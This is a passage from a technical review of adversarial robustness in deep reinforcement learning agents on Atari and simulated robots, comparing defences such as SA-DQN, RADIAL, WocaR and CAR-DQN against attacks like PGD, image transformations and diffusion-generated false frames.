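SA-DQN withstood changes of one grey level, but in Freeway without an attack, the version trained with convex bounds scored 30 points and the standard agent scored 34. If robustness always lowers scores like this, designers would have to weigh a definite loss in ordinary play against protection from attacks that may never happen. The SA-MDP theorems seemed to make some loss likely, because in some games no policy is best in every state once there is an attacker. Later work disputes whether the loss is unavoidable or comes from how researchers train the agents.

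### Penalising the mistakes that matter

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which adds a second term to the usual training loss:

L = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_attack

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The method computes L_attack by using interval tracking to bound each output from below and above. In one version, L_attack is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack, so reducing it usually reduces that loss too. Oikarinen and colleagues used this version for PPO, but they got better results for DQN and A3C agents on Atari by penalising overlap between the ranges of different actions.

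For DQN, let a be the action taken, y another action, and D the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or zero if it doesn't. The penalty for y is

D · max{ 0, highest Q(s, y) − lowest Q(s, a) + D/2 }

Suppose the Q-values are 1.32 for "up", 1.30 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down", and a perturbation could move each of them by up to 0.3. An attacker may well be able to put "stay" ahead of "up", but RADIAL's penalty is only 0.02 × 0.59, or about 0.01, because the two moves are almost equally good. "Down" can't overtake "up", but it comes within the safety margin D/2, and its penalty is 1.02 × 0.09, or about 0.09. SA-DQN would penalise only "stay" here. RADIAL puts less weight on separating moves of similar value, which may be why it reduces performance less in ordinary play.

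The agents were trained against perturbations of up to 1/255, then tested against ten-step PGD at that budget and at larger ones. Scores are averaged over 20 episodes.

| Game and agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, standard DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist, standard A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| Bank Heist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
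| Bank Heist, RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| Road Runner, standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner, standard A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

In Pong, both RADIAL agents won every point at every attack budget. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2 without an attack and 29.1 at 5/255, while A3C never learned the game. Robust training barely reduced RADIAL-DQN's performance in any of the four games.

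Without an attack, RADIAL-A3C scored almost 10,000 points lower than RADIAL-DQN in Road Runner, but it scored well above RADIAL-DQN when perturbations reached 5/255. Under the PA-AD attack, it was far ahead at 3/255.

The standard A3C agents also held up surprisingly well at 1/255. They always took their most probable action in these tests, so random action selection cannot explain their robustness, as it might have in earlier comparisons. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that A3C's more random training helped, as did its network's max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. The pooling layers are probably the more important factor. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a standard A2C agent lost at Pong when attacked with an eighth of this perturbation budget, while this A3C agent won every point.

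RADIAL lowered scores in ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game, then tested them on those levels and on the full range. In Jumper, RADIAL reduced the score from 8.69 to 6.59 on the training levels, but only from 4.22 to 3.85 on the full range. In Fruitbot, it reduced the score by about two points out of 30 on the training levels and not at all on the full range. The standard agents may have learned fine details of the training levels that a robust agent can't use. If so, much of the score RADIAL lost came from details that don't help on new levels. Atari agents train and play on the same game, so a drop in their scores could reflect the loss of such details or of skills that would carry over to new levels.

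The same study introduced the greedy worst-case reward, a quick estimate of the worst possible score. It follows one sequence of moves instead of playing out every sequence an attacker could cause. At each step, it uses the interval bounds to list the actions an attacker might cause and takes the one the agent ranks lowest.

By this measure, SA-DQN scored zero in Road Runner, although it kept 44,300 points under PGD at the same budget. RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. The zero may understate SA-DQN's robustness, because loose bounds add actions to the list that no attacker could cause. The greedy rule can also overstate robustness, since an attacker who plans ahead may find a worse sequence, so the score is a useful estimate but not a guarantee.

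### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

RADIAL still protects each decision separately, although some routes through a game leave less room for error than others. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are fine without an attack, but on the riskier route a single wrong step is fatal. Their method, WocaR, learns a second set of Q-values that assume the worst attack from the next step on:

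Q_worst(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min Q_worst(s′, a′) ], with the minimum over the actions a′ that an attacker could cause in s′

The method gets this list of actions from bounds on the network's outputs and learns the values from moves the agent has already made, so it needs neither a trained attacker nor extra games. The agent then learns to prefer actions that are good by both sets of values, with extra protection for the most important decisions. Solving this equation exactly would give the lowest return that any attacker within the budget could force on a fixed policy. Loose bounds would make the solution lower still, so it wouldn't overstate the worst-case return. However, a trained network only approximates the solution, so its output doesn't guarantee a minimum return.

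### When the best player is also the most robust

Changing a Pong frame by one grey level doesn't change where the ball should go, so a perfect player could make the same move. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generalise this into a consistency assumption. They assume that, for every state s, the action with the highest Q* (the Q-value under perfect play) is the same for every picture the attacker may show in s.

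If the assumption holds, the ordinary optimal policy makes the same moves and earns the same return with or without an attacker. No policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without an attacker, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy, and an agent does not need to give up score to be robust.

The 2024 result shows that every game meeting the consistency assumption has an optimal robust policy. This is compatible with the SA-MDP theorem that some games have none, because the three-state game behind that theorem violates the assumption. Its attacker can make states with different best moves look alike. How closely real games meet the assumption is still an open question.

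Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare because they can occur only within ε of states where two actions tie for the best or where Q* jumps. They estimate that exceptions make up about ε^d of the state space, where d is its number of dimensions, which would be practically zero for an image.

The estimate is right if the ties and jumps are isolated points. But if Q* varies smoothly, with "up" best in one region and "stay" best in another, the ties form a surface between the regions. The share of states within ε of that surface shrinks only in proportion to ε. Ties matter less than jumps, because the wrong move lowers the return only slightly when two moves are almost equally good.

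For Atari, a better argument is that a change of one grey level can't hide where the ball is. However, the agents in these experiments received single frames, so the ball can look the same when moving in different directions, even without an attacker.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, the 2025 extension, replaces the assumption about the game with a restriction on the attacker, who may show the agent only pictures that leave the best action unchanged. Under this restriction an optimal robust policy always exists, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can show the agent a situation where a different action is best.

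### How a small average error can hide a fragile policy

If perfect play is robust, an agent that comes close to it should be nearly robust as well, but standard DQN agents are not. Li and colleagues trace this to the way training measures error. The Bellman error of an action is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

e(s, a) = | E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ] − Q(s, a) |

Standard training reduces an average of the error e over the situations the agent meets. The infinity-error is the largest e in any situation. Li and colleagues weight each error by how often the agent meets that situation.

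Suppose a game has a single decision, and the agent observes a number between 0 and 1. "Up" always earns one point and "stay" earns nothing. A network has learned both values correctly, except in 100 evenly spaced strips, each 0.0001 wide, where it gives "stay" a value of 1.5. The strips cover 1% of the line, so the agent makes the right move 99% of the time, and its average error over both actions is only 0.0075. But the centres of the strips are 0.01 apart, so an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.005 can reach a strip from anywhere and make the agent choose "stay" every time.

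The largest error in this example is 1.5. If it were below 0.5, the value of "up" would be above 0.5 and the value of "stay" below 0.5 everywhere, so no perturbation could change the agent's choice. The example shows that a network can have a small average error and still be fragile, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a network.

The method based on this idea, CAR-DQN, searches for the perturbation that makes the Q-value of the action taken most inaccurate, while computing the training target from clean frames. It also gives more weight to the training examples with the largest errors. Li and colleagues varied this weighting, and the Road Runner results help to separate the two parts of the method:

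| What training reduces | No attack | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on clean frames | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average error, with the worst perturbation of each frame | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| The same, with more weight on the worst examples | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| The same, using only the worst example in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the robustness comes from searching around each frame for the worst perturbation, which SA-DQN and RADIAL also guard against. Giving the worst examples extra weight helps, but training on the single worst example in each batch roughly halves the score. The theory requires a small worst-case error across the whole game, so these results directly support only part of it.

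### The best attacked scores on Atari

The 2025 extension compared four defences under PGD and Huang and colleagues' 2017 attack. The table shows the lower of the two average scores because robustness is judged by an agent's worst result. All four defended agents were trained with bounds of 1/255.

| Game and budget | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
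| Freeway, no attack | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | 0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Freeway, 3/255 | 0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| Freeway, 5/255 | 0 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Bank Heist, no attack | 1,317 | 1,236 | 1,342 | 1,315 | 1,350 |
| Bank Heist, 1/255 | 0 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,347 |
| Bank Heist, 3/255 | 0 | 1,209 | 1,329 | 1,302 | 1,332 |
| Bank Heist, 5/255 | 0 | 1,030 | 733 | 1,041 | 1,191 |
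| Road Runner, no attack | 41,492 | 46,372 | 46,224 | 43,686 | 49,398 |
| Road Runner, 1/255 | 0 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 47,526 |
| Road Runner, 3/255 | 0 | 20,910 | 42,036 | 19,386 | 28,588 |
| Road Runner, 5/255 | 0 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

In Pong, every defended agent won all its points at 1/255, but only CAR-DQN still did so at 5/255.

Under attacks of one grey level, the best agents score about as much as the standard agent does without an attack. SA-DQN therefore lost points in Freeway because of its particular method, not because robustness requires it. Extra practice may explain part of CAR-DQN's high score in Road Runner, since it started from a standard agent that had trained for 6 million steps and continued for another 4.5 million. The results therefore don't establish that robust training makes agents better players.

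No method performs best in every test. In Road Runner, CAR-DQN leads RADIAL by about 1,500 points at 1/255, but average scores in this game have standard errors of around 1,000, so the lead may be due to chance. RADIAL is clearly ahead at 3/255 and 5/255. CAR-DQN also has fewer certified actions in this game, 76% compared with RADIAL's 99.4%. Each certificate covers only a single frame at 1/255 and doesn't guarantee that the certified action is good. WocaR shows no clear benefit from planning for the long term, although this result comes from a reproduction because the official version used a different set-up for the games.

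The scores at larger perturbation budgets are probably too high. RADIAL-DQN scored 42,036 in Road Runner at 3/255 in this comparison, but 9,808 under 30-step PGD in the test that also used PA-AD. The comparison applied no learned attack to the Atari agents, so CAR-DQN's lead in Bank Heist and Pong at 5/255 is provisional.

### Why robust training can still lose score

A policy that is both optimal and robust is useful only if training can find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on CAR-DQN, found a large trade-off between performance and robustness in PPO agents for simulated robots (*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*). They compared ordinary training with training against an attacker that minimises the agent's return, and tested a remedy called BAR-PPO. The table gives the score without an attack, followed by the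 lowest score under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered agents' scores in the absence of an attack by 32% to 72%. The paper attributes this drop to policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere. A very strong attacker sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy. If the path from a mediocre robust policy to a good one passes through fragile ones, training gets stuck at the mediocre policy. In a game with two states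 and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a poor solution.

BAR-PPO combines the ordinary training objective with training against a weaker attacker, which changes the action probabilities as much as possible but does not try to minimise the return. On all four robots, it scored higher than policies trained against the strongest attacker, both without an attack and under the worst one, although the worst attack reduced its score by a larger share. Training against the strongest attacker had therefore failed to find the best policy even for the worst attack, which supports the explanation that it got stuck. Compared with ordinary PPO, BAR-PPO scored higher without an attack on two robots and 4% to 7% lower on the other two. It still lost between a third and two thirds of its score under the worst attack.

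These results don't contradict the Atari scores, because DQN learns differently and an Atari agent chooses from a short list of actions. The robots choose from a continuous range of forces, and the best force usually changes slightly with every change in position, so the consistency assumption would fail almost everywhere. The 2025 proof that the two goals share an optimum also assumes a finite list of actions. Some of the trade-off on robots may therefore remain even with perfect training.

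### Attacks that leave the game winnable

Another way to keep training from getting stuck is to limit how much reward the attacker may take away. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, the agent can never learn to cross. The same attack does little harm on open ground, because nearby positions lead to similar outcomes.

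Their rule is that a fixed share α of the achievable return must survive. For every state and action, some policy adapted to the attack must be able to earn at least

Q_worst + α · (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where Q_clean is the best possible value without an attack and Q_worst the best possible value against the strongest attacker. If these are 10 and 2 points and α is 0.5, the attack must leave at least 6 points within reach. During training, a network estimates the return at different attack strengths, and the method uses these estimates to choose a strength for each situation.

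This makes the trade-off between normal and worst-case performance explicit. Leaving aside a correction term, the agent learns to prefer a safer route if the gain in the worst case is more than α / (1 − α) times the loss in normal play. With α = 0.3, the agent prefers a route that scores 10 points lower in normal play if it scores more than about 4.3 points higher in the worst case. With α = 0.8, the route has to score more than 40 points higher. If the strongest attack would destroy all reward everywhere, the rule leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The agent can then learn to cope with bad observations, but it doesn't learn to avoid dangerous places.

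In a grid world with one goal, a planner that assumed the worst did not approach the goal, while a planner using the new rule with α = 0.3 reached it. The attacker here altered the agent's movements, but the method also covers attacks on observations. Schott and colleagues report that agents trained with intermediate values of α resisted a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance. The rule guarantees that a good policy exists during training, but not that the agent finds it or that it withstands a stronger attack later. Because the method uses estimated returns, even the guarantee that a good policy exists is approximate.

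### Lower bounds on the return

Several methods provide a certificate for a whole episode, which is more informative than one for each action. They do this by adding random noise to every observation before the agent acts. A small perturbation is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can change the probabilities of different episodes only slightly. This limits how far an attacker can lower the average return.

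Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended these bounds to users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They measure an agent's return R by its exponential utility:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

For example, with β = −0.1, an agent that always earns 5 points has a utility of 5, but one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a utility of only 3.8, even though it also averages 5. The method computes a lower bound on U over all distributions of episodes that are close enough to the distribution without an attack. These include every distribution the attacker can cause, and others, so the bound is valid but may be well below the agent's true worst-case utility.

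The guarantee applies only to the agent with the noise added, and the noise may lower its score. The budget also covers the whole episode, whereas the Atari attacker gets a new budget for every frame. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by one grey level produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 0.33. Doing this for 1,000 decisions requires a total ℓ2 budget of about 10.4, so a certificate for a total budget of 1 would not cover the attacks in the Atari tables.

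Li, Panda and Xiang tested the certified bounds on standard OpenAI Gym tasks and on a problem about when to replace a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher bounds than agents trained only for average return, especially at large budgets. But agents trained to be too risk-averse became so cautious that their bounds fell again.

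## Visible but ordinary changes to the screen

The certificates for SA-DQN and its successors cover changes of one grey level per pixel. Moving the whole picture sideways by a single pixel can change some pixels by 255 levels. With a white ball on a black background, for example, the pixels at the ball's trailing edge turn from white to black and those just ahead of it turn from black to white. A person would hardly notice the shift and would play on as before. A small limit on pixel changes therefore excludes changes that people find trivial, and researchers disagree about whether a robust agent should withstand them.

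### Six changes that need no access to the agent

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested such changes on Double DQN agents in five Atari games. She altered brightness and contrast (by multiplying every pixel by α and adding β), blurred, rotated and shifted the picture, changed its perspective by moving the corners one to three pixels, and added image compression artefacts. None of these changes requires the agent's weights. For comparison, she also attacked the same agents with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method.

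Because scores differ so much between games, she reports the impact of each change:

impact = (natural score − score with the change) / (natural score − lowest score in the game)

In James Bond, the agent normally scores about 520, so a score of 70 is an impact of 0.865.

Pixel norms rate a shift as enormous, so Korkmaz measured the size of the changes with LPIPS, a distance meant to match people's judgement of how different two pictures look. A program runs both pictures through a network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal activations:

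LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ (1 / Nₗ) · Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(x) − yₗ(x′))‖²

The outer sum runs over several layers l, and the inner sum runs over the Nₗ positions in a layer. At each position, yₗ is the list of activations, scaled to a standard length, and wₗ gives each activation a fixed weight. Two identical pictures have a distance of 0.

The table gives the impact over ten runs, with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

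| Game | Optimised attack | Rotation | Shift | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.985 (0.049) | 0.998 (0.040) |
| James Bond | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.865 (0.065) | 0.865 (0.012) |
| Pong | 0.995 (0.613) | 0.990 (0.102) | 1.000 (0.246) | 0.996 (0.014) |
| Riverraid | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.942 (0.042) | 0.935 (0.095) | 0.968 (0.042) |
| Time Pilot | 0.567 (0.134) | 0.581 (0.102) | 0.623 (0.117) | 0.624 (0.044) |

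In Bank Heist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees left the agent with 2 points and the optimised attack left it with 15, so both removed almost the whole score. In Pong, shifting the screen by two pixels in one direction and one in the other brought the score down to −21, the lowest possible. The six changes were each tested in five games, giving 30 combinations. In 27 of these, the changed screen was closer to the original by LPIPS than the screen produced by the optimised attack. In 24, the change had a higher impact than the attack, though often by a margin that chance could explain.

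The gap is large only in James Bond, where the agent scores 70 points after a one-pixel shift and 285 under the optimised attack. That attack is weak in this game. It is designed to find the smallest change that alters the action, regardless of how much the new action lowers the score. A shift is the same in every frame, like the fixed directions that had already done more harm in James Bond than perturbations computed anew for each frame. The results show that changes requiring very little computation can ruin a standard agent's performance, but not that they do more harm than the strongest attacks.

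The network's structure probably explains why a one-pixel shift matters so much. In a typical DQN agent, the first layer's filters move across the picture in steps of four pixels, so after a one-pixel shift each filter covers slightly different patches. Later layers have separate weights for each part of the screen. The agent can therefore learn to play from the absolute positions of the ball and paddle instead of the distance between them, and training on an unmoving screen would not penalise this.

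Korkmaz calls these changes imperceptible, which is doubtful for some of her settings. In Riverraid, she used α = 2.4 and β = −275. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the program sets negative values to zero, every pixel darker than level 115 becomes black. By LPIPS, this is still a smaller change than the optimised attack, which is a reason to distrust the measure on Atari frames. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a person can easily see the three-degree rotation she used in Pong.

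### Are robustly trained agents more fragile?

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL, in two of the games. The table gives their impact.

| Change | Bank Heist: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
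| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blurring | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every agent lost almost all of its score, so these settings are too harsh to rank the training methods. The one large difference favours robust training. In Bank Heist, blurring took away nearly all of the standard agent's score but barely reduced the score of the robustly trained SA-DQN agent.

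Korkmaz's main evidence for her claim that adversarially trained agents are more fragile comes from another test, in which she varied the strength of the changes. Over a wide range of settings, adversarially trained agents lost more performance than standard ones. In the most striking example, setting β anywhere from 3.1 to 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but hardly affected the standard agent.

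The lower end of that range is hard to reconcile with other results. A budget of 5/255 allows adding 3.1 levels to every pixel, and SA-DQN kept most of its score in Bank Heist and Freeway under PGD at that budget. Either PGD failed to find a perturbation as simple as uniform brightening, or the collapse depends on the game and on how the agents were trained.

Sun and colleagues repeated four of the changes at mild settings, including a rotation of one degree and a shift of one pixel. These are the scores:

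| Change | Pong: standard DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: standard DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blurring | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better in five of the eight comparisons, equally badly in one, and worse only under rotation and shift in Freeway. Nearly all these scores have a reported spread of zero, so the runs may have been repeats of a single game, and the small differences mean little. Even so, the results contradict the general claim that robust training makes agents more fragile. Robust training seems to help against blurring and to do little against rotations and shifts, while its effect under brightness changes varies from test to test.

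### Robustness or generalization

One can object that Korkmaz did not test robustness. The emulator never tilts the screen, so the agents had no reason to learn to play on a tilted one. The certificates never covered such changes either. Standard agents also fail under them, which suggests an ordinary failure to generalize, and the obvious remedy is more varied training.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that the weakness comes from unfamiliarity, at least in Pong. They tested a defence called DMBP, which uses the agent's recent history to restore each altered frame before the agent acts on it. After they fine-tuned DMBP on randomly rotated and shifted frames, its Pong score was 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. Korkmaz's undefended agents had scored about −21 under the same settings. However, a defence trained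 on rotations may still fail under a change left out of its training.

Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rejects the division between the two problems. She defines a generalization test as a function that modifies the observations, rewards, game dynamics or actions at every step while the trained policy plays. Under this definition, a rotation and a PGD perturbation are functions of the same type. She complains that researchers who propose robust training rarely use tests from other branches of the field, so they can miss a loss on one test when they report a gain on another. Training on shifted or rotated frames is not a sure remedy either. She notes that the advantage of two well-known methods of this kind shrank when other researchers compared them over a hundred random seeds.

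The survey also states that certified agents generalize worse than standard ones, but its only evidence for this is the 2023 experiments. Korkmaz's other 2024 study provides separate evidence by measuring the slope of the loss at each frame. In Road Runner and Freeway, the slope varied much more from frame to frame in SA-DQN agents than in standard agents, so the SA-DQN agents' sensitivity was low in some situations and extreme in others.

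Korkmaz also measured whether a change to the screen alters the direction in which the network is most sensitive. She computed that direction from altered frames, then divided the average squared slope along it on ordinary frames by the largest value any direction could give. A ratio of 1 means that no other direction is more sensitive on the ordinary frames. In Freeway, the ratio was 0.99 for a second set of ordinary frames and 0.14 for rotated ones. In Pong, it was 0.49 for ordinary frames and 0.08 for blurred ones. If rotation makes the network sensitive in new directions, training that protects the agent around ordinary frames may not help it much on rotated ones. This evidence is indirect, because a steep slope does no harm where the best action has a large enough lead over the others.

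SA-DQN did not promise to withstand rotated screens, so an agent's failure on one does not invalidate its certificates. But someone who runs an agent from a camera needs it to handle both rotation and adversarial perturbations, and a camera is much more likely to slip by a degree than an attacker is to get into the agent's memory. If robust training protected against the attacker but made the agent fail whenever the camera slipped, most users would be better off without it. The tests so far are too inconsistent to show whether robust training involves this tradeoff.

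### Drawing a false frame

Rotating or shifting a Pong frame leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddle, so the right move stays the same. Sun and colleagues designed an attack, SHIFT, that moves the ball itself. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Theirs learned from ordinary play, and given the last four frames and actions, it draws a plausible next frame. The attack steers the drawing as follows:

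1. Start with random noise, and let the model remove part of it.
2. Find the action a the agent would take if it saw the emerging picture, and nudge the picture so as to lower Q(s, a), the value of that action in the true state s.
3. Pass the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores frames. It has trained only on real frames and restores unrealistic ones badly, so the program adjusts the picture to reduce the error.
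4. Repeat for five rounds and give the result to the agent.

The attacker needs the agent's network and the true state of the game at every step, but can use the same diffusion model against any agent that plays the game.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true recent frames and changes a detail, for example by adding a car in Freeway or removing a pedestrian in a driving simulator. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the false frames the agent has already received, so the sequence shows an imaginary game.

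SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN all try to keep the agent's choice of action the same when pixels change by a few grey levels. Moving a car changes some pixels by far more. Training against much larger pixel changes would not solve the problem, because an agent that chooses the same action wherever the car is can't play Freeway. Two other defences, DMBP and Sun and Zheng's DP-DQN, use diffusion models to clean up the agent's observations. They can repair a noisy or tilted frame because it looks different from their training frames, but SHIFT's frames look normal.

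### Results against defended agents

The table gives average scores over ten runs. Without an attack, the standard agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Agent | Pong: SHIFT-O, every frame | Pong: SHIFT-O, a quarter of frames | Freeway: SHIFT-O, every frame | Freeway: SHIFT-O, a quarter of frames | Freeway: SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 |
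| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

Every defence failed in Pong, where a single false ball position can lose a point. A PPO agent with DMBP scored 20.8 there under PGD at one grey level, but −12.3 under SHIFT-O. The defended agents kept more of their score in Freeway, but an agent that ignores the traffic might earn around 20 points in that game.

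Sun and colleagues also report that SHIFT-I did about as much harm when it attacked a quarter of the frames as when it attacked all of them. The lower rate understates how much the attack intervenes. Between attacks, SHIFT-I keeps generating imaginary frames and only stops steering them towards bad actions, so the agent never sees the real game. The attack is also limited by speed, since each frame takes about 0.2 seconds to generate, three times as long as an Atari game leaves between decisions.

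Against DP-DQN in Freeway, a one-degree rotation changed 27% of the agent's actions and left it with 27.2 points. SHIFT-O changed only 23% of the actions but left the agent with 21.8 points, so the mistakes it caused were worse. SHIFT-O's frames were also the closest to the true ones by LPIPS, at 0.0008, against 0.0018 for PGD at one grey level and 0.035 for the rotation. LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so a missing car barely changes the score. A small pixel or perceptual distance doesn't guarantee that a frame still means the same thing.

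The evidence that defenders can't detect these frames is weaker. SHIFT's frames had low autoencoder errors, but the attack minimises that error. In Pong, a detector for diffusion-generated images caught 98% of ordinary ones but only 3% to 4% of SHIFT's. The detector had been trained on ordinary diffusion images, so a defender who trained it on SHIFT's output might do better.

### When the frame is simply false

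Even a perfect player would suffer some of these failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one crossing in a hundred has a pedestrian on it and the attacker erases every pedestrian, so that all crossings look empty. Braking loses 1 point and a collision loses 1,000. An agent that acts on the altered picture loses 10 points per crossing on average. One that always brakes loses 1, and no policy that depends on this picture alone can do better. An agent with the true picture would brake only when necessary and lose 0.01 on average. The best defence is therefore to brake even when the screen shows an empty crossing, ignoring the screen as the coin-tossing agent does in the three-state game.

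The consistency assumption of Li and colleagues suggests that a changed frame is a perturbation in the ordinary sense as long as the best action stays the same. A slightly rotated Pong screen meets this condition, so an agent that misses the ball has made a mistake. If the attacker moves the ball, an agent that follows it has responded correctly to false information. The false ball that Huang and colleagues found in 2017 is a borderline case, because the real ball stayed on the screen and a careful player might have worked out from its movement which one to follow.

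An agent can also check a frame against other information. In a game without chance, the last true frames and the agent's own move determine the next frame, so a false frame must either contradict them or follow earlier false frames. Sun and colleagues describe this as a three-way conflict, in which no existing attack can change the meaning of a frame, fit the agent's history and stay close to the true game at the same time. SHIFT-O can make a pedestrian vanish between two frames, which an agent with a memory could notice. SHIFT-I avoids such breaks, but a single true frame would expose it. The score, which the attacker can't alter in the usual threat model, might also expose it. An agent that sees itself return every ball while its opponent keeps winning points has good reason to doubt the frames it sees.

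It is also unclear how much of SHIFT's damage comes from false information. In Freeway, with SHIFT-O applied at every frame, the standard agent scored 1.2 points and SA-DQN scored 19.4. A false car alone should have fooled both about equally, so the attack may also exploit the sensitivity to tiny pixel changes that SA-DQN training removes. The comparison isn't clean, because Sun and colleagues steered the pictures more strongly against the standard agent. An experimenter could separate the two effects by setting up each false scene in the emulator and showing the agent the emulator's picture of it. Any extra damage from SHIFT's version would then come from the pixels rather than the scene they depict.
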